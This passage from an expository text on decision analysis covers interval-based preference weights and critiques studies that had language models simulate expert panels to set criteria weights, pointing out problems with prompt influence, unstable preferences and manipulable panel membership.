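which here gives 0.16 / (0.45 × 0.544), or 65%. Each further answer makes the region smaller.

| What the expert has said so far | Package P's lead | Share of weights under which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safety swing first, cost second, delay third | −0.14 to +0.40 | 65% |
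| Also: the safety swing is worth at least the other two together | −0.05 to +0.40 | 87% |
| Also: the cost swing is worth at most 40% of the safety swing | +0.04 to +0.40 | 100% |

The third answer settles the choice without anyone having to give an exact weight. In the second row, the 87% share is weaker support for Package P than it looks, because the package loses under the expert's original swing weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which satisfy both of that row's conditions.

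The share is not a probability, because it treats all the weights in the region as equally likely, and the expert was never asked whether they are. It also depends on whether the trade-off is expressed in points or in dollars. If delay stays at 50 points and the cost swing is equally likely to be worth anything from 40 to 53.3 points, Package P wins in 50% of cases. In dollars, the same interval is $75M to $100M per percentage point, and if every price in it is equally likely, the package wins in 57% of cases. An analyst who reports a share should say which quantity was assumed to be uniformly distributed.

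*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* shows how much intervals can narrow a set of options in practice. The specialist valued a two-level improvement in cost at 4% to 10% of an equal improvement in feasibility, on scales with four levels. Cost therefore had only 1% to 4% of the total weight, so its interval could hardly affect the result, even though it was wide in relative terms. With bounds on both the weights and the probabilities, four of the six plans remained. The researchers eliminated one more by comparing the plans at the same prior probability that crayfish were present and the same chance of detecting them.

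They eliminated a plan only if its highest possible value was below another plan's lowest. That test is too cautious, because it lets one plan use the most favourable weights while its rival uses the least favourable. Doing nothing survived it, and so did removing crayfish by fishing. But the specialist gave these two plans identical scores on every attribute, and fishing had some chance of eradicating the species while doing nothing had none. Fishing is therefore at least as good under every set of weights, and comparing the plans at the same weights would have eliminated doing nothing. (Fishing presumably costs something, but a scale with four levels was too coarse to show it.)

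When an option is better in one part of the region and worse in another, these methods leave the choice open. The analyst can then ask for a comparison that would cut the region near the break-even line, or collect better facts. The analyst could also choose the option with the best worst case, but this replaces the missing preference with a rule that the expert may not accept. A developer can also change the options. For example, Package P would win at all three of the expert's prices if the engineers could reduce its compute cost from $30M to $26M.

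### Language models as simulated experts

Because interviews take time, some researchers have a language model play the experts instead. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 5 simulate a panel with four roles, including a security engineer and an operations manager. The panel weighted ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which people practise defending against attacks. To set the weights, it compared the criteria in pairs on the 1-to-9 scale of the analytic hierarchy process. Realism received a weight of 0.317, security and isolation 0.254, and cost 0.016.

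Those weights put the cyber range PowerCyber ahead of another, ENIGMA, which would have won by 2.9 to 2.4 with equal weights and the same scores. The prompt may have influenced the weights, because it told the model to consider realism, safety, scalability, maintainability and training effectiveness in every comparison but did not list cost. The comparisons passed the usual consistency test, but the prompt had also asked for consistency. Kampourakis and colleagues call the weights illustrative and acknowledge that no human panel has validated the framework.

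*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to play ten stakeholders in Germany's energy transition. Each simulated stakeholder proposed weights, and the framework averaged the resulting totals to rank four possible pathways. The simulated panel then chose one that led towards net-zero emissions. This choice is weak evidence of what real stakeholders want, because the panel was instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. The paper reports no comparison with human weights.

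They present the freedom to change the panel's membership as an advantage, because it lets a planner explore how different groups would affect the choice. That freedom also makes the result easy to manipulate. For example, the average weights of the four security engineers and four product managers put Package P 0.008 behind the baseline. Adding a fifth simulated engineer with the same weights as the other engineers costs almost nothing and puts the package 0.010 ahead.

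*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated preferences are stable enough to use. In the first experiment, a small model played three members of a clinic's staff and rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. At first, in all 12 comparisons, each role gave its own concern more weight than the other roles did. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this was clearly true in only 3 comparisons and clearly reversed in 6. When the roles also exchanged arguments, it was clearly true in 1 and reversed in 3.

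The written arguments were also a poor guide to what had changed. In the later rounds, 96% of valid responses cited another role's argument. But when the researchers raised the clinic's average waiting time, only 9% of responses listed that figure among the information used. So a long transcript, such as the 250,000 words Ross and Ross kept, may not show what produced the weights.

Boresta and colleagues also took it as a good sign that the waiting-time rating rose when waits were longer. But in an additive model with a linear value function and a fixed range, the weight should stay the same however long the wait is. A longer wait already lowers the score, so raising the weight as well counts the wait twice.

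Their second experiment inferred weights from the choices two larger models made between ways of running an emergency department. The options differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit, and each pair appeared in both orders. The last column of the table converts the published weights into an exchange rate. With a weight of λ on waiting time and ranges of 15 minutes and 63 hours, one minute of waiting is worth 4.2λ / (1 − λ) weekly opening hours.

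| Model and role | Same choice in both orders | Chose the option that was better on both counts | Weekly hours worth one minute less waiting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 26% | 7 of 10 | 10 (0 to unlimited) |
| 9B, physician | 19% | 9 of 10 | Unlimited (0 to unlimited) |
| 9B, operations | 23% | 8 of 10 | Unlimited (5 to unlimited) |
| 27B, patient | 35% | 10 of 10 | 13 (10 to unlimited) |
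| 27B, physician | 29% | 10 of 10 | 11 (9 to unlimited) |
| 27B, operations | 61% | 10 of 10 | 8 (6 to 17) |

(9B and 27B are sizes of the model Qwen3.5, in billions of parameters.)

The smaller model picked the first option about 85% to 90% of the time. Including the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of new choices in only two of the six cases, the larger model's patient and operations roles. The intervals describe uncertainty within the fitted choice model, so even the narrowest one doesn't account for the possibility that the role had no stable trade-off.

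The operations role also produced a near-tie similar to Package P's. Two configurations tie at a weight of 0.6583, or about 8.1 hours per minute. The fitted weight (0.6446) and the average over simulated repetitions (0.6620) fall on either side of this value, so they select different configurations, although the difference in total value is only 0.2%.

Planning for the worst case can't make up for weights like these. For the smaller model's patient and physician roles, the interval covered every possible weight, so the worst-case rule chose the same configuration for both and would have done so regardless of the model's answers.

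None of the three studies compared its weights with those of human experts. Boresta and colleagues leave that comparison for future work. Both of their models were small, but the larger was more consistent. Leading commercial models might therefore do better, although consistent weights could still be wrong.

A useful test would give real and simulated security engineers the same swings and ranges and compare their prices in dollars. The simulation should predict an engineer's price better than the average of her colleagues' prices does, because that average is the obvious substitute when she is unavailable. A developer can use a model that has not passed this test to find confusing questions before the interviews, but has no good reason to use its weights in a release decision. A developer that simulated the panel with its own model would also control the training, the prompt and the choice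 of roles.

The time saved may be smaller than it looks, because people don't have to judge every option. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven stakeholders about the energy supply of a German university campus and used their preferences to evaluate 691 alternatives.
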